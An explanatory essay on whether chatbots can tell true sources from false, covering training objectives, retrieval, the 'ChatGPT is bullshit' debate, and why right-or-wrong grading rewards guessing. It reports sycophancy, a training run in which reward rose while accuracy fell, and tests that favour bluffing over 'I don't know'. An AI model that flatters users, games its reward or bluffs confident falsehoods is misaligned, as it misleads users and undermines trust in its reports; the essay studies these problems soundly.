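# Whether AI systems can tell true sources from false ones

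## How chatbots produce answers and what tracking the truth means

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions with text from a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of writing. Many people now ask chatbots the questions they once typed into a search engine. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. The answers are often right, but they also include hallucinations, plausible but false statements that the model presents as fact. Many answers also draw on web pages of very uneven quality. Whether a chatbot can tell a true source from a false one depends partly on what its makers trained it to do, and no stage of that training targets truth in general.

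### Pretraining

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most of the text comes from the web. Web crawls supply 85.3% of Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens that has been published in full.

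At each position the model receives the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares this forecast with the token that the writer in fact used, and changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, written θ) so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

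Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave it beforehand. The loss is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token. In Lopez-Paz's (2026) examples for this kind of loss, from *Against All Likelihood*, the loss is 0.01 when the right token had a probability of 0.99, 0.67 when it had 0.51, and 4.6 when it had 0.01. *RLP* (2025) proposes an addition to next-token prediction but still calls next-token prediction the standard pretraining objective.

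The "right" token in this formula is whatever the writer wrote. Suppose that a corpus contains the words "the capital of Australia is" a hundred times, followed by "Canberra" in 70 cases and "Sydney" in 30, and that nothing in the surrounding text helps predict which city comes next. The loss is lowest for a model that gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%, at an average of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is more accurate about geography but has a higher average loss, 1.39, because its loss is 4.6 each time a mistaken writer put Sydney. But if the mistaken writers share a style or publish on the same kind of website, a model can lower its loss by learning who tends to make the mistake.

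### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook by Verma (2026), divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, using the same loss as pretraining. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this loss for a model that parses documents, and the only change is that the model predicts each token from an image and an instruction as well as the preceding tokens.

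Preference tuning uses human judgments instead of example answers. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer, and further training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

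Sources disagree about what raters reward. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they prefer polished answers and mark down "I don't know", so the method teaches models to sound fluent and confident. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations* credits the same method with significant gains in truthfulness. Both can be right if raters catch some errors and miss others. Reynolds (2026) predicts such a split in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, with gains in truthfulness concentrated where raters have evidence about the facts. Elsewhere, the model learns what raters approve of. Reynolds treats sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as a clear case of a system accurately tracking the wrong target.

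For some tasks, a program can judge the answer by running a unit test on code, checking a proof, or comparing a sum with the known result. This comes much closer to rewarding correctness, but only for what the program can check, and the reward can still diverge from what it is meant to measure. Verma describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Reynolds points out that even when the check is sound, a model that has learned arithmetic with a checker cannot tell whether a current figure is right.

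### Retrieval and citations

A model's pretraining data ends at some date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but its data stopped in September 2024, according to Barolo. Retrieval gives the model newer information. Software turns the question into a search, fetches documents from the web or a database, and places passages from them in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Material in the prompt is called "in context" to distinguish it from what the model learned during training. The model still predicts one token after another, but a paraphrase of the passages becomes a likely continuation because they come before the answer. Reynolds lists ways retrieval can fail while appearing to work: the index is out of date, the software has cut a passage in half, or a passage matches the question's wording but is about something else.

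Products attach citations to answers in different ways. In a simple design, the software numbers the passages, instructs the model to put a number after each sentence, and then converts each number into a link. The model predicts the number as it does any other token, so this design doesn't guarantee citation support (that the linked document states or implies the sentence). Other designs produce the answer first and then search for passages that match it. A model without retrieval can also write a reference from its training alone. Reynolds expects such references to be commonly made up, because training preserves the general patterns of text better than particular titles and author lists.

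### The argument from training

An argument against trusting chatbots with sources starts from these facts about training. Stated in full, it runs as follows.

1. Pretraining rewards likely text.
2. Post-training rewards answers that satisfy raters or graders.
3. Neither likelihood nor satisfaction is truth.
4. So the system does not track truth. *(First inference, from 1–3.)*
5. So the system cannot tell true sources from false ones. *(Second inference, from 4.)*

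Lines 1 and 2 describe the training fairly, though less so for tasks where a program checks the result. Line 3 is hard to deny. Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, because improbable things happen (someone wins the lottery every day) and a lie becomes highly probable text when enough people repeat it. There is also a proof that a pretrained model will make some errors even when its training data contains none. Shao concludes only that hallucinations will persist as long as next-token prediction remains the core mechanism, which is a much weaker claim than line 4.

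Evidence can test the argument's two inferences. A system trained for something other than truth can still track the truth, because getting the facts right may be the easiest way to hit its target. A bookmaker, for example, learns a lot about horses in order to make money. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann reply that in many contexts we should expect systems to track the truth in order to accomplish other goals. Reynolds discusses a small demonstration, Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its moves changed accordingly.

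In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha takes the opposite view, that current models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false, and that truth therefore cannot constrain what they generate. Othello-GPT is some evidence against this view, but does not refute it, because the moves of an Othello game determine the position of every piece, while the text of the web leaves much about the world undetermined. Reynolds therefore expects internal models like Othello-GPT's to be weaker where the text leaves out what matters.

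The inference from line 4 to line 5 has a different gap. People who cannot judge a claim about heart valves can often tell a cardiology journal from an advertisement. A model might also distinguish sources by style, layout or the publisher's name, without being able to judge the claims themselves. Conversely, a model could hold plenty of accurate information and still accept whatever document the software puts in its prompt.

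### Truth-tracking

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1981 that knowledge requires more than being right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, his condition is that if a claim were false, the person would not believe it. A chatbot meets this condition if it would not have asserted the claim had the claim been false. Nozick added a second condition, that if the claim were true, the person would believe it. The second condition matters for chatbots because a system that declined every question would satisfy the first.

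Being accurate is not enough to track the truth. The encyclopedia describes a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water when, by luck, there is water at that spot. The traveller's belief is true, but he would have held it even if there had been no water. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a quiz can score 100%, but it would keep giving the same answers after the facts changed.

Whether a language model meets Nozick's condition depends on which change in the facts one imagines. If France had settled on Lyon as its capital centuries ago, writers would have written "Lyon" and the model would have learned it. But if the French government had moved to Lyon last week, a model without retrieval would still answer "Paris". Reynolds, who uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, calls the dependence in the first case "derivative" and reserves "live" for a route by which a new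 fact can reach the current answer. Derivative dependence requires that somebody corrected the texts against the facts and that the effect of those corrections survived training. Propagandists would have written the same things whatever the truth was, so a model that learns faithfully from them repeats their claims whether or not they are true.

Most epistemologists now reject Nozick's condition as a requirement on knowledge. The usual objection is that it implies a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, notes another objection, that on Nozick's account one can know "p and q" without knowing q. Both are objections to a definition of knowledge, and the condition can still be used to describe how an output depends on the facts. A chatbot could face a practical version of the demon, since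 one that reports correctly from honest documents might report just as smoothly if someone had forged them all.

Tracking the truth also differs from caring about it. The blog *sotto voce* retells a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a brain injury leaves a woman named Bertha believing that each deer she sees is a horse, while she reliably reports a deer. Her statements track the truth even though her beliefs don't. A thermometer tracks temperature without having any beliefs or concerns. Some philosophers argue that chatbots are indifferent to truth. This is a claim about caring, so it could be correct even of a system whose answers tracked the truth very well.

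### Reliable sources and true claims

Source reliability is how often a source's factual claims are correct, which doesn't settle whether any particular claim is correct. Suppose a medical journal is right in 95% of its claims and a supplement seller in 60%. The journal could still misprint a table and mistakenly list a drug as safe in pregnancy, while the seller's website correctly warns against it.

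Suppose a journal is right 95% of the time, a seller is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the chance that the journal is right and the seller wrong is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. When the two disagree, the journal is therefore right 0.38 / 0.41, or about 93%, of the time. Always siding with the journal is a sensible policy, but it will be wrong in about 7% of disagreements. To do better, the reader needs evidence about the claim itself.

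Source credibility is how believable a reader or a model finds a source, whether or not the source deserves it. Some pages make no serious claims. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were factual. The publisher's record on factual claims would have been little help with that page, because the system needed to recognise that it was a joke.

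### Four questions

The argument from training runs together several abilities that a system could have or lack separately. They call for different tests.

1. **Does the model track truth?** High accuracy is not enough to show it. A test has to vary the facts, or the evidence for them, and see whether the answers follow.
2. **Can the model rank sources?** Here a researcher asks it to rate publishers or documents and compares the ratings with their actual records.
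3. **Does the model act on the ranking?** Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that correctly signals when the readings drift, and staff who ignore every alert. A chatbot could likewise rate a website as unreliable when asked, and repeat its claims when the same page turns up in a search.
4. **Do the model's citations support its claims?** Someone has to open the cited document and read it. A true sentence can carry a link to a page on another subject, and a false sentence can carry a link to a page that really does contain the falsehood.

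## The paper "ChatGPT is bullshit" and its critics

"ChatGPT is bullshit" gives the best-known philosophical version of the argument from training. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow published it in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024, and within weeks people had read it more than 400,000 times, according to Times Higher Education. They use "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without concern for its truth, and they apply it to everything ChatGPT and other chatbots write, including correct answers. Even if they are right, a system that is indifferent to truth in their sense might still give answers that depend on what is true.

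### Lying and bullshit

The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay "On Bullshit" appeared in 1986 and became a book in 2005. A liar, as traditionally defined, says something he believes is false and intends the hearer to believe it, so he has to keep track of what he thinks is true. Frankfurt's bullshitter ignores whether what he says is true. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading writes whatever will sound informed, and some of it may be right. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because the liar at least recognises the truth's authority.

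For most of his essay, Frankfurt treats a lack of concern with truth as enough to make something bullshit. But in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he adds that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. An unprepared student, for instance, pretends to be reporting what he has learned.

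Hicks and colleagues point out that some of Frankfurt's own examples lack this deception. Marlboro's advertisements suggested that smokers were as brave as cowboys, but the advertisers were hardly pretending to believe it. Fania Pascal once told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over, but she is unlikely to have meant to mislead him about whether she knew how such a dog feels.

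They therefore divide bullshit into two kinds, soft and hard. Both involve indifference to the truth of what one says, but hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Humphries, in the recorded explanation *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, describes the soft kind as simply an utterance "produced without regard for the truth". Since soft bullshit requires no intention of any sort, a machine might produce it.

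### The argument about ChatGPT

The case that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit has five steps.

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce text that passes for human writing. So it still does not intend to convey truths.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its output is true.
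5. Text produced with that indifference is bullshit, and it is soft bullshit if there is no intention to mislead anyone about the enterprise.

One objection is that a rock also has no intentions, but it isn't a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions, and that its makers designed it to make those sentences convincing.

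Hicks and colleagues are less sure about hard bullshit, which requires an intention, but they suggest two ways ChatGPT might have one. The first is that its training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers think selection gives things functions that are directed at a goal, much as intentions are. If training selected for passing as an ordinary conversational partner, ChatGPT's function is to mislead people about what it is. The second uses Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means ascribing beliefs and desires to a system to predict its behaviour. Hicks and colleagues think that ascribing to ChatGPT a desire to convey truth leads to bad predictions, and that ascribing a desire to seem like a person leads to better ones.

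Which expectation better predicts ChatGPT's output depends on the question. Someone who asks for the capital of Mongolia and expects the true answer will predict "Ulaanbaatar", while someone who expects only human-sounding text has no reason to predict it over several other cities. When the request is for references on an obscure subject, expecting only human-sounding text may work better. Hicks and colleagues say the case for hard bullshit rests on controversial views about the mind, but they don't think the issue matters much, since a student who hands in a ChatGPT essay without caring whether it is true is a bullshitter either way, and ChatGPT is then a "bullshit machine".

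### The objection to "hallucination"

Hicks and colleagues want "bullshit" to replace "hallucination". People who hallucinate seem to perceive something that isn't there. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, their popular restatement of the argument in Scientific American, uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. A language model doesn't perceive anything, so it cannot misperceive. The word also suggests a malfunction, although the model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. They think "confabulation", which in psychology means filling a gap in memory without intending to deceive, has a similar fault because it implies that the model is otherwise trying to report what it remembers.

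Hicks and colleagues also worry that people who think of the errors as misperceptions will try to correct them by connecting the chatbot to better inputs, such as a search engine or a database. They judged that such attempts had failed.

The fact that one process produces both right and wrong answers proves little. A weather forecaster uses the same methods for forecasts that turn out right and those that turn out wrong, and the forecasts still depend on the weather. The practical worry is based on how well particular systems worked in 2023. One of these linked ChatGPT to the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha, which moderately improved ChatGPT's answers, although ChatGPT often sent it badly formed queries. The worry may not hold for newer products.

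Other critics of the term "hallucination" also reject "bullshit" as a replacement. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for their mistakes. Mácha keeps "hallucination" only because it is customary, and thinks chatbots differ from Frankfurt's bullshitters. A bullshitter understands the norm of truthfulness and could follow it if he wished, but in Mácha's view a language model has no concept of truth.

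### From the design to the output

ChatGPT's answers could depend on the facts even if its designers did not aim it at truth and it has no intention to convey truths. Consider a pupil who wants a good mark and doesn't care when the Battle of Hastings took place. If the teacher marks from an accurate answer sheet, the pupil will learn to write 1066, and would have learned to write 1067 if the battle had taken place then. If the teacher rewards only neat handwriting, the same indifferent pupil may write any date.

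Hicks and colleagues grant that a likely continuation will often be true, provided that people write true sentences more often than false ones. They compare ChatGPT to a human bullshitter whose talk is convincing partly because some of it is true. Where ChatGPT does track truth, they write, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally". That describes how the tracking comes about, and ChatGPT could still track truth to a considerable degree in this way. But they also advise readers to be wary of relying on any of its outputs. To support that advice, they would need to show that the outputs depend on truth too weakly or too unevenly to be useful, which doesn't follow from ChatGPT's lack of an intention to tell the truth.

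### Sensitivity that nobody specified

Knowledge and abilities can arise as by-products. A bookmaker learns about horses in order to make money, and eyes evolved because natural selection favoured the animals that left more offspring. Mácha quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggests two ways language models could become sensitive to truth. Post-training usually rewards true answers, though imperfectly. Even without such rewards, the best possible prediction of the next word may require generally true beliefs about the world.

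Mácha also quotes Mollo and Millière (2025), who argue that training on human preferences selects internal states because they help the output meet standards that involve the world, including factual accuracy. This poses a difficulty for the hard bullshit argument, which relies on the idea that selection confers functions. If selection for human-like text gives ChatGPT the function of passing for a person, then selection for accurate answers gives it, to some extent, the function of being accurate. Hicks and colleagues describe ChatGPT's training almost entirely as next-word prediction, so their account of its intended function leaves out much of what its designers did.

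Training a model only to predict text could also favour truth, because true text is often more regular than false text. A model that memorised the sums of all ordered pairs of three-digit numbers would have to store 810,000 of them, while a model that had learned to add could complete any correct sum, including ones it had never seen. Careless errors follow no comparable rule. Text about the world is less regular than arithmetic, but accurate reports of an earthquake still agree because they describe the same event, while independent mistakes about it differ from one another.

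The usual reply is that this sensitivity is an accident of the training and will fail wherever the likely statement isn't the true one. Some errors are repeated more often than the truth. Mácha cites research on large collections of text in which the myth that humans use 10% of their brains appears much more often than the correct statement. Collections from before 2020 also contained far more sentences calling Pluto the ninth planet than calling it a dwarf planet. A model that learned only how often people write each sentence would get both wrong. Against Chalmers, Mácha asks what "optimal" prediction means. If it means picking the statistically most probable words, it requires no beliefs about the world. If it means being truthful, it will conflict with probability, because some true claims are improbable.

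Mácha's dilemma shows that probability and truth are different, but Chalmers did not deny that. He suggested that a system might need an accurate picture of the world to get the probabilities right, and Mácha contradicts this without showing that it is false. A model trained to predict both neurology textbooks and magazine quizzes would predict better if it represented both what is true of the brain and what the quiz will claim. It would then have the information it needed to tell the two sources apart. But given the opening lines of a magazine quiz, it would still continue with the myth about the brain, because the quiz would have contained it. Post-training would have to teach it to answer from the textbook.

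A model's sensitivity to truth may be accidental in the sense that nobody planned it, but it doesn't follow that each true answer is a matter of luck. Nobody planned eyes either, and they are reliable in daylight and poor in the dark. Chatbot users need to know where a chatbot stops being reliable. Conceptual argument cannot establish that boundary, but researchers can look for it by measuring sycophancy and indifference to truth, or by using probes, simple classifiers that try to read off from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true.

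### Fisher's version of the charge

Fisher thinks Hicks and colleagues are broadly right to compare language models with human bullshitters, but that Frankfurt's account doesn't fit as easily as they suppose. She is willing to treat indifference as a mere lack of concern, which sets aside the doubt one might have about whether a mindless machine can be indifferent if indifference is a state of mind. Her main objection is that Frankfurt's bullshitter says things, and on the standard view saying something requires intentions. If the wind in the trees sounds like "shhh", or stones on a beach happen to spell "hi", nobody has said anything.

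If ChatGPT has no intentions, it is not a speaker, and it says nothing whose truth it could be indifferent to. This objection targets the part of the argument that looked safest, the claim that a system without intentions is trivially a soft bullshitter. Fisher allows that, in a looser sense of "say", a sentence says whatever the conventions of English make it mean. But she argues that Hicks and colleagues are describing an activity, so they need a speaker.

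Her own definition avoids mental states. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with claims it hasn't assessed as true or false. Requests for fiction don't count, because the user doesn't want or expect facts. A checking procedure takes the place of a person's concern for the truth, and a model that only generates one word after another has no such procedure.

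On this definition a chatbot can stop bullshitting. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It wrote five paragraphs about a countryside visit in the summer of 1992, with details such as photographers and a good-natured smile. In November ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying that there was no known record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its possible outputs, although she does not claim to know the cause. Two answers are weak evidence for this, because chatbots choose among likely words partly at random, and further training could have made such denials more probable without adding any check.

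The software could genuinely check an answer by comparing a finished draft with published material before the user sees it, or by recognising a factual question at the start and passing it to a database or a calculator. Fisher thinks ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting when it hands a calculation to Wolfram Alpha and reports the result.

But assessing a sentence is different from tracking the truth. A thermometer tracks the temperature without assessing anything. A chatbot that compares every sentence with web pages does assess its output, but if the pages are propaganda, false sentences that agree with them will pass. The check is only as reliable as the documents chosen for it, so a chatbot could escape Fisher's charge and still be unable to tell a true source from a false one.

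Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) criticized Hicks and colleagues in "Cut the crap". Wyatt, in the slides for a talk, takes their criticism to be that a definition of chatbot bullshit should concern the output, and he proposes one based on the output's quality. Hicks and colleagues count an accurate, well-supported answer as bullshit just as much as an invented one, so their label cannot help a reader choose between the two. A definition based on quality could separate them, but only after somebody had examined the answers, and it would have trouble identifying an answer that was right by luck.

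### The truth representation problem and the truth source problem

Mácha's preprint, posted in January 2026 without peer review, divides the difficulty differently, into two problems. The truth representation problem is that a model has no adequate internal representation of propositions. The truth source problem is that nobody supplies the model with true propositions reliably marked as true. Its inputs are the training text, the user's prompt, any search results, and the system prompt (operator instructions that users often cannot see), all of which can contain errors.

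Either problem can occur without the other. A model trained only on true sentences might learn that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 and that Ernest Rutherford won it in 1908, and still produce a sentence that dates Rutherford's prize to 1911. A model that represented every proposition perfectly would still produce false sentences if its training text was full of errors.

Mácha holds that representation is the main cause of hallucination. On this account, typical hallucinations appear nowhere in the training text, so a bad source cannot explain them. Mácha argues that a system must represent truth to produce only true claims, but truth belongs to propositions, and language models represent meaning at the level of tokens. Mácha cites attempts to edit what a model has learned as evidence. According to Mácha, De Cao and colleagues (2021) corrected a model that had given Namibia's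 capital as "Namibia" instead of Windhoek, and the correction made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the model had stored the two facts separately, changing one should not have affected the other.

However, Mácha later grants that models do represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors, the lists of numbers with which a model computes. This is a weaker charge than the opening one, taken from Steven Pinker, that nothing in the model corresponds to a proposition. Storing facts in this overlapping way explains why correcting one answer can spoil another, but it doesn't prevent the answers from depending on the facts. As a remedy, Mácha proposes a separate vector for each basic proposition, but no working system has put this into practice.

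The truth source problem is real, but people have it too. Historians work from chronicles that don't mark which sentences are true, so they ask who was present, who copied from whom, and who had a reason to lie. Training text and search results contain a lot of similar evidence, such as corrections, bylines, and disagreements between independent witnesses. A model could in principle use this evidence, but it takes experiments to find out whether models do.

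Mácha's distinction also helps in designing such experiments. If a model still invents facts when all its documents are accurate, the documents are not the cause. If it answers well from accurate documents but repeats claims from a planted false one, the problem is how it handles sources. Mácha expects that web search will not fix the representation problem, so a chatbot with excellent sources would still hallucinate.

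### What the argument establishes

People believe a doctor or a witness partly because that person has committed to telling the truth and will be held responsible if they don't. If Hicks and colleagues are right, a chatbot makes no such commitment, however sincere it sounds, because it does not intend to convey truths. People can still rely on it as they would on an instrument, based on its record in similar conditions. The argument is a good reason to ask for that record, but it can't be used to predict what the record will be. It also doesn't show that models can't tell good sources from bad, since a system indifferent to truth might do this well if training rewarded it.

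Some of the premises concern the meaning of words, and four others are empirical. No experiment will settle whether something without intentions counts as indifferent or as saying anything.

- **Training aims at human-like text and not at accuracy.** This fits pretraining better than post-training.
- **Nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.** Scientific American puts the point in almost these words. It holds for a model that only generates text, and may be false of a product that compares its drafts with other documents.
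- **The sensitivity to truth that models acquire is too weak to rely on.** To test this, researchers need questions on which common belief and fact diverge, because elsewhere a model that follows common belief will look accurate.
- **Connecting a model to better sources does little good.** Hicks and colleagues relied on early reports here. A proper test would vary the quality of the documents and see how the answers change.

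## A birthday question and why training rewards guessing

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

If DeepSeek-V3 had learned a wrong date from a website, it would probably have given that date each time. It gave three different dates, which suggests that it had no information about the birthday and was choosing among dates that seemed about equally likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to both stages of training. Pretraining produces them even when every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training fails to remove them because most of the tests developers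 use to compare models give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". Nature published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### The Is-It-Valid problem

In the part about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with judging whether a finished answer is valid, a task they call Is-It-Valid. They imagine a test in which half the items come from true text and half are picked at random from all plausible false statements. A classifier has to label each item as valid or as an error.

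Any language model can take this test, because it gives each string of text a probability. The rule is to label a string valid if its probability is above a threshold, and an error otherwise. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible false strings. A model's mistakes on the test then set a minimum for its mistakes when it writes. Corollary 1 of the 2025 preprint gives that minimum:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

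- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of plausible strings that are valid, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible strings that contain an error. The bars mean the number of strings in each set.
- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a string the model writes belongs to $\mathcal{E}$.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model mislabels, using the threshold $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
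- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Take all the strings to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model writes one of them and how often one of them occurs in true text.

Of the 365 possible statements about a person's birthday, one is valid and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It therefore misclassifies only the true half of the test, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No string is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The minimum error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date is wrong.

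The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. If the model gives a false string a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, it writes that string more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the time, but the string makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test. The model can also make the opposite mistake and give valid strings too little probability. A calibrated model writes low-probability strings, those with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, about as often as they occur in valid text. Since there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid strings, few of the low-probability strings it writes can be valid, and the rest must be errors.

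Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model wrote its high-probability strings too often or too rarely compared with the training data, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so training tends to correct the mismatch. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining.

### Facts that appear once

A person's name or job doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only learn it from text that states it. To estimate how many birthdays the training text lacks, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. If any one of those 20 million were removed, the remaining corpus would lack that birthday. Likewise, if someone collected more statements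 in the same way, about 20% of them would give birthdays that the corpus lacks.

True text usually answers these questions with a date, so a calibrated model does too, and it has to make the date up. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, so those need not be the ones it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues use the number of birthdays that appeared once to estimate how many the model never saw.

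The exact statement subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s \;-\; \delta \;-\; \frac{2}{m} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With $s$ at 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. For ten thousand, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with enough examples, a calibrated model can have an error rate of about $s$, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

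The percentages weight each question by how often it comes up in the training text. Einstein's birthday comes up often and models rarely get it wrong, while many other people's birthdays appear only in one obituary. A chatbot will therefore make fewer errors than the formula suggests if its users mostly ask about famous people, and more if they research their ancestors.

### What the bound assumes

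Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains plenty, so they expect higher error rates in practice. But because their bound holds even when the sources are perfect, choosing sources more carefully would not remove errors of this kind. It would help only to the extent that the better sources contained facts the model lacked.

The bound is also informative only when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. On a true-or-false question with one right and one wrong answer, the ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 1 and the bound is useless. The 20% estimate also applies only to facts that follow no pattern. Most country capitals appear in the training text many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

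Some errors have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The question contains the spelling, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D.

The bound depends most of all on calibration. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it is a terrible predictor of text. Suppose that in true text, the answer to a certain birthday question is the date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. The model answers "I don't know" 100% of the time, so $\delta$ is 0.9. It mislabels only the true date, which makes up 45% of the test. Twice 0.45 minus $\delta$ is zero, so the bound allows an error rate of zero.

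Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that could also avoid hallucinating. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise argues that they are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Shao's prediction that hallucinations will persist as long as next-token prediction remains the core mechanism is therefore too strong. Post-training can move a model away from the probabilities it learned in pretraining and teach it to decline to answer where typical text would supply a date.

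### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores 0.6 points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores slightly better on average than abstaining.

To make abstention worthwhile, the test has to penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$, stating it in the question, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, the average score for answering is

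$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 60% guess then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 next to the 75% threshold, but this is a slip, since its own formula gives 3 and the Nature version uses 3.

| Stated threshold | Penalty per error | Average score, 60% sure | Average score, 80% sure |
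|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams, such as India's JEE, have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the model's instructions, which they call an open rubric. Students guess in an exam that doesn't penalize errors, but most know not to guess when a friend asks for directions. A model could likewise adjust to the stakes if they were stated, but without a stated penalty it has no information about how much caution the examiner wants.

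Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so bluffing may score higher than admitting ignorance there too.

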